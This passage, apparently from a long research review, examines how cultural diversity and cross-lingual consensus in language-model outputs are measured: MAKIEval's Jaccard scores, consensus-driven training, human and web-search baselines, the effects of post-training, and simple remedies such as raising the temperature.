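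MAKIEval would miss both markers. Its extraction step would keep harira and drop the explanation, and its matching step would look for harira's country of origin. If the entry listed Algeria, the dish would get the maximum score for specificity and granularity, as it would in a sentence that treated it as an ordinary dinner.

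## How is consensus measured, and is agreement a good sign?

The diversity, specificity and granularity scores each describe what a model writes in one language. Consensus compares two. Zhao and colleagues send a model the same prompt in both languages, collect the Wikidata identifiers of the entities it names in each, and calculate the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

consensus = identifiers in both sets ÷ identifiers in either set

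A score of 0 means that the two languages share no entities, and 1 means that the sets are identical.

In the illustration about American readers, the English texts name two books and the German texts name three, and only *To Kill a Mockingbird* appears in both. That is one shared book out of four, or 0.25, but the published figure is 0.5. The overlap coefficient, a related measure, would give 0.5 because it divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set. The researchers loosely call the score an "overlap rate" in the appendix, so their code may differ from their formula. A mistake seems more likely, since a specificity score in the illustration is also wrong.

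### What the models scored

Zhao and colleagues average each model's scores over all topics and pairs of languages:

| Model | Average consensus |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 |
| Mistral | 0.11 |

These numbers make the overlap look smaller than it is. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.2 share a third of their items, and at Mistral's 0.11 they share about a fifth.

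Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models reach higher consensus, since the three models with the highest consensus scores are the ones they class as large. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, so the two Llama models are a better comparison, and the larger one does score higher. But the four small models range from 0.11 to 0.18, a wider gap than the one between the two Llamas, so size is not the only cause.

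The averages hide large differences between pairs of languages. For GPT-4o-mini's texts about food, averaged over all the countries in the prompts, some of the scores were:

| Languages | Consensus on food |
|---|---|
| German and English | 0.29 |
| Japanese and Korean | 0.27 |
| Italian and Spanish | 0.26 |
| Arabic and Persian | 0.24 |
| Simplified and Traditional Chinese | 0.23 |
| Hindi and English | 0.15 |
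| Traditional Chinese and Hindi | 0.11 |
| Traditional Chinese and Italian | 0.11 |

### Shared tastes or missing names?

Zhao and colleagues point to the high scores among European languages and between Japanese and Korean. They suggest, without testing it, that people in the same region see their own and other countries' food in similar ways, and that models learn these views from food blogs, reviews and regional discussions.

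The European part of the pattern is fairly strong. Overlap averages 0.25 across the six pairs among German, English, Italian and Spanish, compared with 0.19 across all 78 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues found higher overlap among European languages in the other models too. East Asia fits the pattern less well, since Japanese overlaps more with German (0.23) than with Simplified Chinese (0.20) or Traditional Chinese (0.16).

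The overlap between the two forms of Chinese is the hardest to explain by region. It is slightly lower than the overlap between German and Italian, though one would expect it to be the highest of any pair, because the two forms mostly use the same names for dishes, written in partly different characters. Traditional Chinese also overlaps less than Simplified Chinese does with ten of the other eleven languages, and they tie on Thai.

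Gaps in Wikidata could produce this, because it stores names for different written forms of Chinese separately and volunteers fill in some more completely than others. If a model names the same dish in two languages but Wikidata has its name in only one, the program will probably match the dish only in that language and count it as a difference between the two.

Missing names are common even for well-known items. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) examined the tenth of Wikidata's items with the most Wikipedia page views, and found that many lacked names in German, Spanish or French. Coverage was worse for less popular items. Kronk's figures for people, set beside GPT-4o-mini's scores for food, follow the order that missing names would predict:

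| Language | People in Wikidata with a name in this language | Overlap with English on food |
|---|---|---|
| German | 68% | 0.29 |
| Spanish | 54% | 0.22 |
| Chinese (Simplified for the overlap) | 42% | 0.18 |
| Hindi | 18% | 0.15 |

Four languages is a small sample, and names for people are only a rough guide to names for dishes. The amount of text online is also a confounder, because languages with fuller Wikidata entries tend to have more of it, and models may know more in those languages.

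Missing names cannot fully explain which languages overlap most. Japanese overlaps most with Korean, but if missing names were the only cause, it should overlap most with English or German, which have the best coverage. Arabic and Persian also overlap more with each other than either does with any European language.

Better evidence comes from a test that involves no database. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026), gave three models multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages. All three models were less consistent across the five languages with less text online, including Persian, Korean and Arabic, than across English, Chinese and Spanish. The smallest model's agreement score was 0.27 for the five languages with less text and 0.46 for the other three, on a scale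 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So part of the disagreement between languages comes from the models themselves.

The regional explanation and missing names therefore probably both contribute. Researchers could separate their effects by recalculating consensus using only entities that have a name in all 13 languages. If Japanese and Korean stayed near the top and the two forms of Chinese rose to a similar level, the regional explanation would be much more plausible.

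### Why identical habits can score well below 1

The sizes of the two sets limit the score. Suppose a model lists 15 dishes in Hindi and 40 in English, and all 15 are among the 40. The sets have 15 items in common out of 40, so the score is 0.375, the highest possible for sets of these sizes. The overlap coefficient would be 1, but it can overstate agreement when one set is small. A set containing only one very common dish, such as rice, can score 1 against almost any other set.

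| Items in each set | Items in common | Jaccard similarity | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 40 | 15 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 40 and 40 | 22 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 40 | 1 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows have nearly the same Jaccard similarity for different reasons. In one row, the model uses part of its English repertoire when answering in Hindi. In the other row, it names 18 dishes in each language that it never names in the other language. Publishing the set sizes alongside the score would make these cases easy to tell apart.

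Jaccard similarity, like the count of distinct items, also ignores how often each item appears. Suppose a model names paella in 490 of 500 texts in both German and English, and the remaining ten texts in each language name ten different dishes, none shared between the languages. The two sets then have one item in common out of 21, for a score of 0.05, although a German text and an English text picked at random would both feature paella 96% of the time. An alternative is to compare each dish's share of mentions in the two languages, take the smaller share, and add these up across all dishes, which gives 0.98 here. Both numbers are useful because the low one shows that the rare dishes differ.

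Chance also lowers the score. Suppose a model names dishes with the same probabilities in two languages, and each batch of 500 texts contains the same 20 common dishes plus 20 rare ones from a very long list. If none of the rare dishes appear in both batches, the score is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33, which is only slightly above the 0.29 for German and English.

Failed matches could have a similar effect. The program misses 32% of foods on average. If a model named the same dishes in two languages and the program missed that share independently in each, the score would be about 0.5. This estimate overstates the problem, partly because a dish with no Wikidata entry would drop out of both sets without affecting the score.

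For these reasons, a consensus of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how high the score could have been. Splitting the texts in one language into two halves and comparing them would be an easy way to find out. The published results give 1.00 for each language against itself, but only because the program compares each set with an exact copy. A score of 0.29 between German and English would be high if two batches of German texts scored 0.35, but low if they scored 0.9.

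### Stable knowledge or sushi in every language

A model that answers "sushi" to every prompt about a Japanese dinner, in all 13 languages, has a consensus of 1. Its consensus would still be 1 if it also answered "sushi" to every prompt about Peru, because the score only compares answers to prompts about the same country.

High consensus can mean that a model has stable knowledge of a culture and can use it in any language a person writes in. It can also mean that the model repeats the same narrow picture in every language. Zhao and colleagues lean towards the first interpretation when they define the score, describing higher consensus as a sign of more stable "cultural grounding". Later in the paper they are more careful, saying that overlap may be useful for answering factual questions in several languages, while differences may be better for storytelling or for adapting a text to local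 readers. They conclude that neither an increase nor a decrease is always better.

Differences between languages can be reasonable even when the prompt names a country. A story written in German about a family in Osaka might mention ramen, which German readers will recognise, while one written in Japanese might mention a home-cooked stew familiar in Japan. Differences are even easier to defend when the prompt names no country, because the prompt's language is then the only cultural cue, and a model with perfect consensus would be ignoring it.

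Diversity helps to separate the two meanings. An overlap of 0.8 between two sets of 60 dishes would be fairly good evidence of broad and stable knowledge, but the same overlap between two sets of five would not. Even a broad set could contain the same mistakes in both languages. Resck and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same wrong answer in every language is perfectly consistent but has an accuracy of zero.

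Their own measure of agreement avoids rewarding a model that always gives one answer. It adapts a standard statistic, Fleiss's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the same one 90% of the time in every language, whatever the question. Two of its answers will match by chance 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so if 82% of its answers do match, kappa is 0. If the model always gives the same answer, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers set the score to 0. They also count each invalid answer as different from every other answer, so a model cannot raise its consistency score by giving invalid answers.

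A similar correction should be possible for entities. Researchers could compare the overlap between German and English texts about Japan with the overlap between German texts about Japan and English texts about Peru. If the two overlaps were equal, the model would be naming the same dishes regardless of country, and its consensus would not be evidence of knowledge about Japan.

### Training models to agree with themselves

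In May 2026, two groups proposed using agreement as a training signal. This is appealing because nobody has to write down the correct answers, a task that is expensive for everyday culture and sometimes impossible.

Resck and colleagues try to stop models from changing their answers with the language of the question when they know who the user is. For example, a model may answer a British user's question about literature with Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. To reduce this, they ask the model each question in eight languages and take the most common answer, provided that it appears in at least two languages and no other answer is equally common. They then train the model to prefer that answer in every language, using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

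Agreement rose in all three models, by between 0.07 and 0.10. The side effects varied:

| Model | Agreement (kappa) | Answers that fit a stated nationality | Accuracy on cultural questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 0.31 → 0.41 | 42% → 43% | 63% → 62% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.41 → 0.48 | 50% → 43% | 70% → 62% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 0.58 → 0.66 | 58% → 56% | 73% → 71% |

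Llama is a clear example of agreement rising while knowledge falls. After training, its answers were more consistent, but it got more cultural questions wrong and its answers reflected the user's stated nationality less, which was the original complaint. A gentler version of the training recovered most of the loss.

Training on the most common answers moved no country's share of the models' answers by more than 1.2 percentage points, even though the answers chosen for training leaned further towards the United States than the models' original answers, by up to 4.1 points. Resck and colleagues recommend this training only where the user's identity determines which culture is relevant. They warn that the same technique could impose one culture's answers in every language.

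Despite the title of *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026), Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen rely mainly on agreement within each language. They have a model answer a cultural question several times in English and several times in the local language, and measure how similar the answers are within each language. They assume the model knows more in the language with more consistent answers. They then translate the most typical answer from that language into the other, and train the model towards it there.

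They tested this on Llama 3.1 with BLEnD, a collection of everyday questions about 16 countries and regions. The average score in English rose from 53.6 to 58.9, with gains for every region. (The paper's text gives the gain as 5.03 points, but the table implies 5.37.) When they picked the training answers at random instead of by steadiness, the score reached only 55.9, so steadiness is somewhat informative about which answers are good.

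Almost all of the improvement was in English. The published average for local languages rose slightly, from 45.7 to 45.9, but this includes the United Kingdom and the United States, where the local language is English. Without them, the average fell from 40.7 to 40.5. Scores rose in five of the 14 remaining regions, including Spain and Mexico, and fell in nine. Ethiopia's score in Amharic fell from 4.2 to 1.7. Soegeng and colleagues attribute such losses to a shortage of training examples in languages with little text. This is plausible, but local scores also fell for China and South Korea.

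Both methods treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. This works when the sources are independent, but eight languages inside one model are not, since the model uses many of the same parameters for all of them. If most of what it learned about Ethiopian food came from a few English websites, it may repeat their mistakes in every language. Neither study used entity scores, so we don't know whether this kind of training would narrow the range of dishes in free text. That seems a real risk, because training every language towards the most common answer makes other answers less likely.

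### Agreement among people

"Consensus" has an older and quite different meaning in anthropology. Cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney and colleagues introduced in 1986, is a way to infer what a group believes without an answer key. The researcher asks many people the same questions and calculates how strongly each pair of people's answers correlate. If one underlying pattern explains much of the agreement, the group probably shares a set of beliefs. People whose answers follow that pattern closely get a higher "competence" score, and the group's inferred answer to each question is an average weighted toward those people.

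The strength of the shared pattern comes from the eigenvalues of the grid of correlations:

strength = largest eigenvalue ÷ sum of all the eigenvalues

Pothugunta and Lalor, in *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), applied the theory to ten countries and 12 topics from the World Values Survey. They compared people's answers with answers from ten models, each given six versions of a prompt about the country, which made 60 artificial respondents per country. These are survey opinions, so the results say nothing directly about dishes or books, but they show how agreement can mislead in either direction. For the five countries with less ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), three of the topics came out as follows:

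| Topic | Questions where models and people had the same consensus answer | Strength of shared pattern, models minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.31 |

On corruption, the models mostly gave the same answers as people but agreed with one another too much. On science and technology, they agreed with one another on answers that people often did not share. On happiness, people shared a fairly strong pattern that the models did not reproduce, though the gap was only −0.03 in the five more diverse countries, which include Malaysia and the United States.

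The exaggerated agreement is partly a product of the design. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, so they are likely to resemble one another, and the researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all random variation. Asking a model to answer for a country may also produce the same typical citizen 60 times, whereas the survey includes many different people. The failure on happiness is harder to explain this way, since these choices should have made the models agree more.

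Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high competence score indicates closeness to the majority, not better cultural knowledge. The same caution applies to MAKIEval's consensus measure, which has no human majority for comparison.

### Agreement between models

In a third sense, "consensus" means similarity between models. *CultureForest* (2026) is a set of 5,378 questions about social norms, such as how to greet someone or negotiate in a meeting, in 53 countries and regions. The researchers scored each model on each country, ranked the countries by score for each model, and calculated the correlation between each pair of models' rankings. They call the average correlation "consensus". A value of 1 would mean that all the models do best and worst on the same countries.

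When models judged whether each of four described actions was appropriate, most pairs had correlations between 0.52 and 0.76, excluding one outlier model. When the models wrote their own answers, the correlations rose to between 0.72 and 0.98, and that model was no longer an outlier. The increase was largest for questions about family, where the average correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.96. The paper concludes that open-ended writing makes models' "geographic-cultural preferences" more homogeneous.

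This is suggestive, but the scoring could account for some of it. A single small model graded all the open-ended answers. If it graded answers about Ghana more harshly than answers about Sweden, every model's score for Ghana would fall and the rankings would look more alike. The judging task had no such grader. It also gave a point only when all four judgements were right, and it had only about 13 questions per country on a topic such as family. Rankings based on so few right-or-wrong results are noisy, which lowers correlations. The open-ended task gave partial credit, which reduces the noise.

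Models with similar rankings can also give different answers. Two models could both do well on Italy and badly on Ghana while recommending completely different dishes for each country. To check for this, researchers would need to compare the dishes themselves, for example by calculating the Jaccard similarity between two models' answers to the same prompt in the same language. Zhao and colleagues' released data would allow this comparison for all seven of their models.

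## How narrow are models compared with people, web search and earlier models?

Llama 3.1 averages about 39 different entities per prompt in MAKIEval, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. Judging whether either model is narrow requires a baseline, such as the number of entities people would name for the same prompt. If 500 people each wrote a short text about someone having dinner, they might name 300 dishes between them, or they might name 40.

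A baseline can also be too low to show whether models are narrower than people. Jiang and colleagues found that in 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But people's answers to the same request would almost certainly also score well above 0.2. Jiang and colleagues say that the unrelated pairs only illustrate the scale.

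The best baseline depends on the question. People's answers help show whether models narrow what readers would otherwise hear, and web pages show what they could have found by searching. Older models show whether the problem is getting worse. Comparing a model with an earlier stage of its own training can help locate the cause.

### Ten people on X

Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024), in *Growing a Tail*, asked eight models to name three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. They asked each model each question ten times, which gave up to 30 answers, and counted the different names by hand. For comparison, they took the first ten replies to the same questions on the social network X, where they had asked people not to use search engines or language models.

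| Question | Ten people | Six models, average | GPT-4 and Gemini, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 25 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Television series | 25 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Cities | 27 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

Most of the models repeatedly named Charles Darwin, Karl Marx and Abraham Lincoln. The people named 25 different historical figures in only 28 answers (one person gave one name instead of three).

Average entropy ranged from 2.1 to 2.9 for the models and from 4.6 to 4.7 for the people. These values are consistent with base-2 logarithms, so raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of items. For historical figures, that number is about 4 for the six models and 24 for the people.

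The six models' average entropy for cities is 2.9, which corresponds to about 7.5 equally common cities, but they named only 5.2 different ones on average. At least part of the gap comes from the researchers' adjustment, which assigns each model a small probability of giving each answer that any model produced under any setting. This makes the most repetitive models look slightly more varied than they were, so the plain counts are easier to trust here.

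A larger group of people would probably have widened the gap. At least 22 of the 28 historical figures appeared only once, so the formula described earlier estimates coverage at 22% at most, which means at least 78% of further answers should be new. When Shur-Ofry and colleagues checked three more replies, seven of the nine figures named (78%) were new.

These results are dated, because the researchers collected the models' answers between July 2023 and February 2024, from systems such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3. They set the temperature of the six models to 0.3, which encourages repetition. At a temperature of 1.0, the same models named 7.8 historical figures on average, still less than a third of the people's total.

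The human answers have problems too. The ten people were replying to posts from one researcher's account, so they were not a representative sample. Replies on X are also public, so someone who saw that Darwin was already listed may have chosen a less obvious name, which would exaggerate how varied people's answers are.

### One respondent or many?

A more basic objection is that asking a model ten times is closer to asking one person ten times than to asking ten different people. One person's answers would vary less, because someone who thinks of Darwin today will probably think of Darwin again tomorrow.

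Shur-Ofry and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but point out that ten users who ask the same model will get nearly the same answer. This is a good defence of the comparison if the concern is what users read. If millions of people ask one model instead of asking each other, they will hear about fewer historical figures. But the comparison does not show that a model has a narrower range of ideas than a person.

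*CogGym* (2026) compares people and models on cognitive experiments. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and compared the spread of its answers with that of people's. They also asked the model to predict how people's answers would be distributed. On text experiments, the median difference from the human distribution was 0.29 for the repeated answers and 0.11 for the predictions. The model could therefore describe a variety of answers that it rarely produced in its own answers.

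A fairer test of narrowness would compare a population of people with a population of models. *The One-Word Census* comes close to this. It compares 105 models with American undergraduates from around 2004, who had listed examples of categories such as fruit. For 14 categories, the researchers gave each model one vote and counted each student's first answer:

| | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|
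| Share of votes for the top answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The models' answers were much more concentrated than the students', even though the students were a narrow group themselves. Answers that at least one student had also given received 92% of the models' votes, but those votes covered only a small part of the students' range. For example, 14% of the students named an orange as their fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers did.

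The table probably overstates the gap, though, because each model's vote was its most frequent answer, while each student's was a single response. Suppose every model says "apple" 40% of the time and three other fruits 20% of the time each. Apple would win 100% of the models' votes, but only about 40% if the researchers drew one random answer from each model. Even so, it would be surprising if the gap disappeared with random draws.

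People's answers are not more varied than models' answers on every question. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States because they were thinking of home. The models, which have no home country, named it in only 2 of 820 answers.

Free text shows a similar gap. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of 1,000 photographs with human captions from Geograph, a collection of photographs of British places. It measured how far each text's embedding lay from the average of its group. The mean distance was 0.73 for people and about 0.4 for models. This measures variation between whole texts, not between the items they mention. The human captions also had many authors, so the comparison raises the same question about populations.

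New human baselines may be getting harder to build. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid respondents on three prompts, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Older data like the students' lists avoids this problem but is out of date.

### Forty web pages

Wright and colleagues compared models with web search. They tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT models) on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as democracy or plastic waste, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as Diego Maradona for Argentina.

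The researchers measured the diversity of claims in 1.7 million answers written by models. Another model broke the answers into about 70 million short statements, and a program grouped statements that implied each other, so that two wordings of one claim counted once. The researchers then rarefied the samples to equal coverage and calculated Hill-Shannon diversity. Diverse claims don't imply diverse cultural entities, because a model could make many different claims about Maradona and still have every Argentine character eat steak.

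For the search baseline, they took up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic and broke these down in the same way. They also tested each model with retrieval, which means that a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The average results, from a statistical model that allows for differences between systems, were:

| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
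|---|---|
| Models without retrieval | 940 |
| Models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Web search | 3,111 |

Web search was at least 18.7% ahead of every model, including the most varied, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results had lower coverage than the models' answers and the researchers did not correct for this.

Forty pages by different writers again represent a population rather than one person, and few people read that many pages on a topic. Wright and colleagues make clear that the comparison concerns what users see collectively. Timing may also have helped the search results, because the researchers ran the searches on 1 January 2026, when there was more to say about Donald Trump or Javier Milei than any of the models had learned in training. Some of the additional claims on the web must also be wrong or trivial.

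The advantage of smaller models was modest compared with that of retrieval. Medium-sized models averaged about 910. Models with up to 8 billion parameters scored 219 points (about 24%) higher, and models with 27 billion or more scored 186 points (about 20%) lower.

Retrieval helped most with general topics and for the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gains were closely related to how varied the search results were (a correlation of 0.73), as expected, since the models could only use what the search had found. The searches used Google's US settings, so a search from Addis Ababa might have helped more with Ethiopian topics.

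Without retrieval, scores were about the same for most countries but higher for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. The models are unlikely to have more information about Ethiopian history than about American history, so the higher scores may come from more fabricated details where the models had less information.

Wright and colleagues also examined whether models reproduce English-language or local-language knowledge. They took claims that models made without retrieval about topics from eight countries and matched them to Wikipedia pages in English and in the local language. The matches to English pages were significantly more diverse for five countries, and the matches to local-language pages were not significantly more diverse for any. For example, a user who asks in English about a German event is more likely to get the English-language account than the German one.

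Some of this is unsurprising because the questions were all in English, and the result does not show what a model would write in German. The method could also favour English, because the English page may contain more claims to match and a program can probably match two English sentences more reliably than an English sentence and a Korean one. The result still matters for specificity scores, because a model may write about a country largely from foreigners' descriptions of it.

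### More claims, similar answers

Wright and colleagues tested models released between late 2022 and August 2025, and the newer ones generally made more varied claims. Qwen was the only family without an upward trend. The biggest jumps came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, which scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o.

Wright and colleagues present this as a counterweight to Jiang and colleagues' finding of persistent sameness. In that study, two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page. The researchers also pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models for each request, and the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average.

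Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 answers would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote them, and from one if the models had nothing in common. The observed number is eight, so the models overlap but are not interchangeable.

Newer models still seem to repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers to the same prompt were, using 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity was 0.805, about the same as Jiang and colleagues had found.

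Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Suppose an older model gives the same 20 facts about the Berlin Wall in every answer, and a newer model gives the same 100 facts in every answer. The diversity of claims rises from 20 to 100, but the similarity between each model's answers stays the same because both models repeat themselves completely. More detailed answers could therefore explain part of the rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues found.

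As a check, Wright and colleagues also measured answers from the models they tested using Jiang and colleagues' method, the average similarity of embeddings, though with a different embedding model. Most of the improvement over time disappeared, and so did the effects of retrieval and model size. GPT-5 was one of the few exceptions, with an average similarity 0.2 lower than GPT-4o's. Web search results were still more varied than the models' answers.

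They argue that embeddings are too coarse to detect the change. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a similarity of 0.94 to a sentence that says he is not. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the similarity scores meaningless, because a reader who gets the same essay with a few facts changed may reasonably feel that it is the same essay.

The requests were different too. Jiang and colleagues repeated each request word for word, and more than half of the real-world requests they drew on were for creative content. Wright and colleagues asked for information and varied the wording 200 ways. Models could easily have improved at giving information about K-pop without producing new metaphors for time.

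Neither study shows whether models now name a wider range of dishes or books. MAKIEval's models are too old for its scores to show this either. The 2026 models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study wrote metaphors, which are not cultural entities. Rerunning MAKIEval's prompts on current models would be a simple way to find out, with the released data from the older models as the baseline.

### Before and after post-training

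Developers build a model in two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on people's or models' preferences and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compare post-trained models with their base models. They asked both versions of eight open model families for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and collecting 50 answers to each. They then extracted keywords from the answers and sorted these into 48 topics. The keywords were less varied after post-training, and least varied in the larger post-trained models.

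Their main contribution is to show which topics became more or less common after post-training. Renewable energy became far more common, while nuclear energy, social and political approaches, and alternative economic systems became rarer. The same method gave similar results for poverty and homelessness, where post-trained models favoured retraining workers and a universal basic income, and mentioned landlord and pension reforms less often.

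The odds that an answer mentions renewable energy are about 45 times as high for a large post-trained model as for a small base model. The paper describes this as about 45 times more likely, but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the probability itself rises by less. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, 45 times the odds would mean about 92%, a large increase but less than fivefold.

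Base models are a convenient baseline because researchers can give the base model and the assistant the same prompts, but they are a weaker standard for what a model should write. They tend to ramble, and a rambling answer touches on more topics than a short one. Many of the prompts asked for the best solution in a sentence, so an assistant will leave more out just by following this instruction. Peter and colleagues filtered irrelevant material from the answers, but that would not remove this effect. However, the effect can't explain why renewable energy in particular gained so much.

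The stage of post-training that reduces diversity most seems to vary between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages. Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most of it during preference training. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity, but its creative writing won only about half of its comparisons. The tasks included mathematics, coding and summarisation, so the results may not apply to stories about dinner.

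Preference training could narrow a model if it rewards one good answer and penalises others that people like just as much. Jiang and colleagues tested part of this idea by having 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and comparing their ratings with the scores of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The scores matched people's ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. This fits the explanation, but some of the drop is inevitable because correlations fall when the items differ less. The researchers also did not train a model on these scores to see whether its answers became narrower.

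The main evidence on why models are culturally narrow is about training data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a Cohere model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets by whether they contained cultural content, such as foods, holidays or social norms.

| Dataset | Used for | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | pre-training | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | supervised fine-tuning | 12% |
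| UltraFeedback | preference training | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | training in reasoning | 0.8% |

They describe this as a funnel in which cultural content shrinks at each stage. The content clearly drops overall, but not at every stage. They write that preference data has less cultural content than fine-tuning data, but their own figures show more.

The share dropped mainly because post-training data contains a lot of mathematics and code, which rarely mention food or holidays. But it also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, it was 88% in the pre-training data and 49% in the fine-tuning data.

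Part of this difference comes from the method. The researchers labelled whole documents for pre-training but only the prompts for post-training, and a long web page has many more chances to mention a festival than a one-line question. Annotators also disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

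Post-training data can be rich in cultural content. Two datasets included for contrast, both written by volunteers or paid contributors around the world, had cultural shares of 68% and 50%. The share in real conversations between users and models was 24%, which may be a better target than the 65% in web pages. The fine-tuning data has about half as much cultural content as users' requests do.

Sahu and colleagues did not measure whether models trained on this data produce a narrower range of cultural items, so the funnel is a plausible but unproven cause. Their training experiments give it mixed support. Further training of a small model on only the cultural part of a dataset hardly improved its scores on cultural tests. Keeping all the data and adding labels for features such as culture and country worked better, raising accuracy by 8 points on a test of social norms.

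With the labels, accuracy fell by a point on BLEnD's questions about everyday life, the test closest to cultural entities. Cohere's own summary, *The Culture Funnel* (2026), lists the gains from labelling but not this small loss.

### Simple remedies

Users and companies can make answers more varied without retraining a model. Shur-Ofry and colleagues tried raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 and adding the words "answer from diverse perspectives" to the question. The six models' average number of different answers, out of about 30, changed as follows:

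| Setting | Historical figures | Television series | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Temperature 1.0 and the added words | 13.3 | 17.5 | 13.6 |
| Ten people | 25 | 25 | 27 |

The added words alone increased variety by about 20% to 60%, less than the higher temperature did. Combining the two increased variety by more than the sum of their separate effects. The error rate was 3% or less under every setting.

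Combining several models helped only with the higher temperature and the added words. At the default settings, the six models' 180 answers contained just ten historical figures, because the models tended to name the same people. With both changes, the number rose to 37. That is more than the 25 from people, but the models gave more than six times as many answers. By entropy, which is a fairer comparison, the combined models were more varied than people only on television series.

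Later studies suggest that rewording a prompt makes answers more varied only if the new wording asks for something different. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to name people in various professions, and got about 33 different names whether the prompt said "a computer scientist" or "any computer scientist". When Schaeffer and colleagues made larger changes to their requests for metaphors, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

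However, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance, and far more answers were too unusual to classify. The new wordings seem to have made the most common idea less dominant without adding many alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were good.

Another option is to change the language a model reasons in before it answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that answers were more varied when the model reasoned in a mixture of languages than in English alone. This could suit cultural topics, since models name different dishes and books in different languages, but the main tests used general open-ended requests.

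Researchers disagree somewhat about whether such measures are enough. Jiang and colleagues tested min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and found that 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. They conclude that changes to training are also needed, partly because users should not have to adjust settings themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p had never been shown to affect variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They add that companies could reword prompts automatically, which would spare users the effort.

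Models can give more varied answers without drawing on a wider range of cultures. In Shur-Ofry and colleagues' tests, the models named up to three times as many television series after the changes, but on average at least 97% of the series still came from the United States, Canada or Britain.

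## What happens when models adapt content to another culture or a less-resourced language?

In most of the tests so far, a model writes something new. People also use models to adapt existing material, such as a maths exercise or a recipe, for readers in another country, and to write in languages with little text online. In 2026, researchers applied entity measures to both uses.

### Filling blanks in Haitian Creole

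More than 13 million people speak Haitian Creole, but few digital resources exist for it. In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo found that most of the models they tried could not write more than a few coherent sentences in Creole. They chose a medium and a large model from the French company Mistral because Mistral's Creole was the most coherent. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem with Hausa and Yoruba, which they dropped from MAKIEval because models wrote them so badly.

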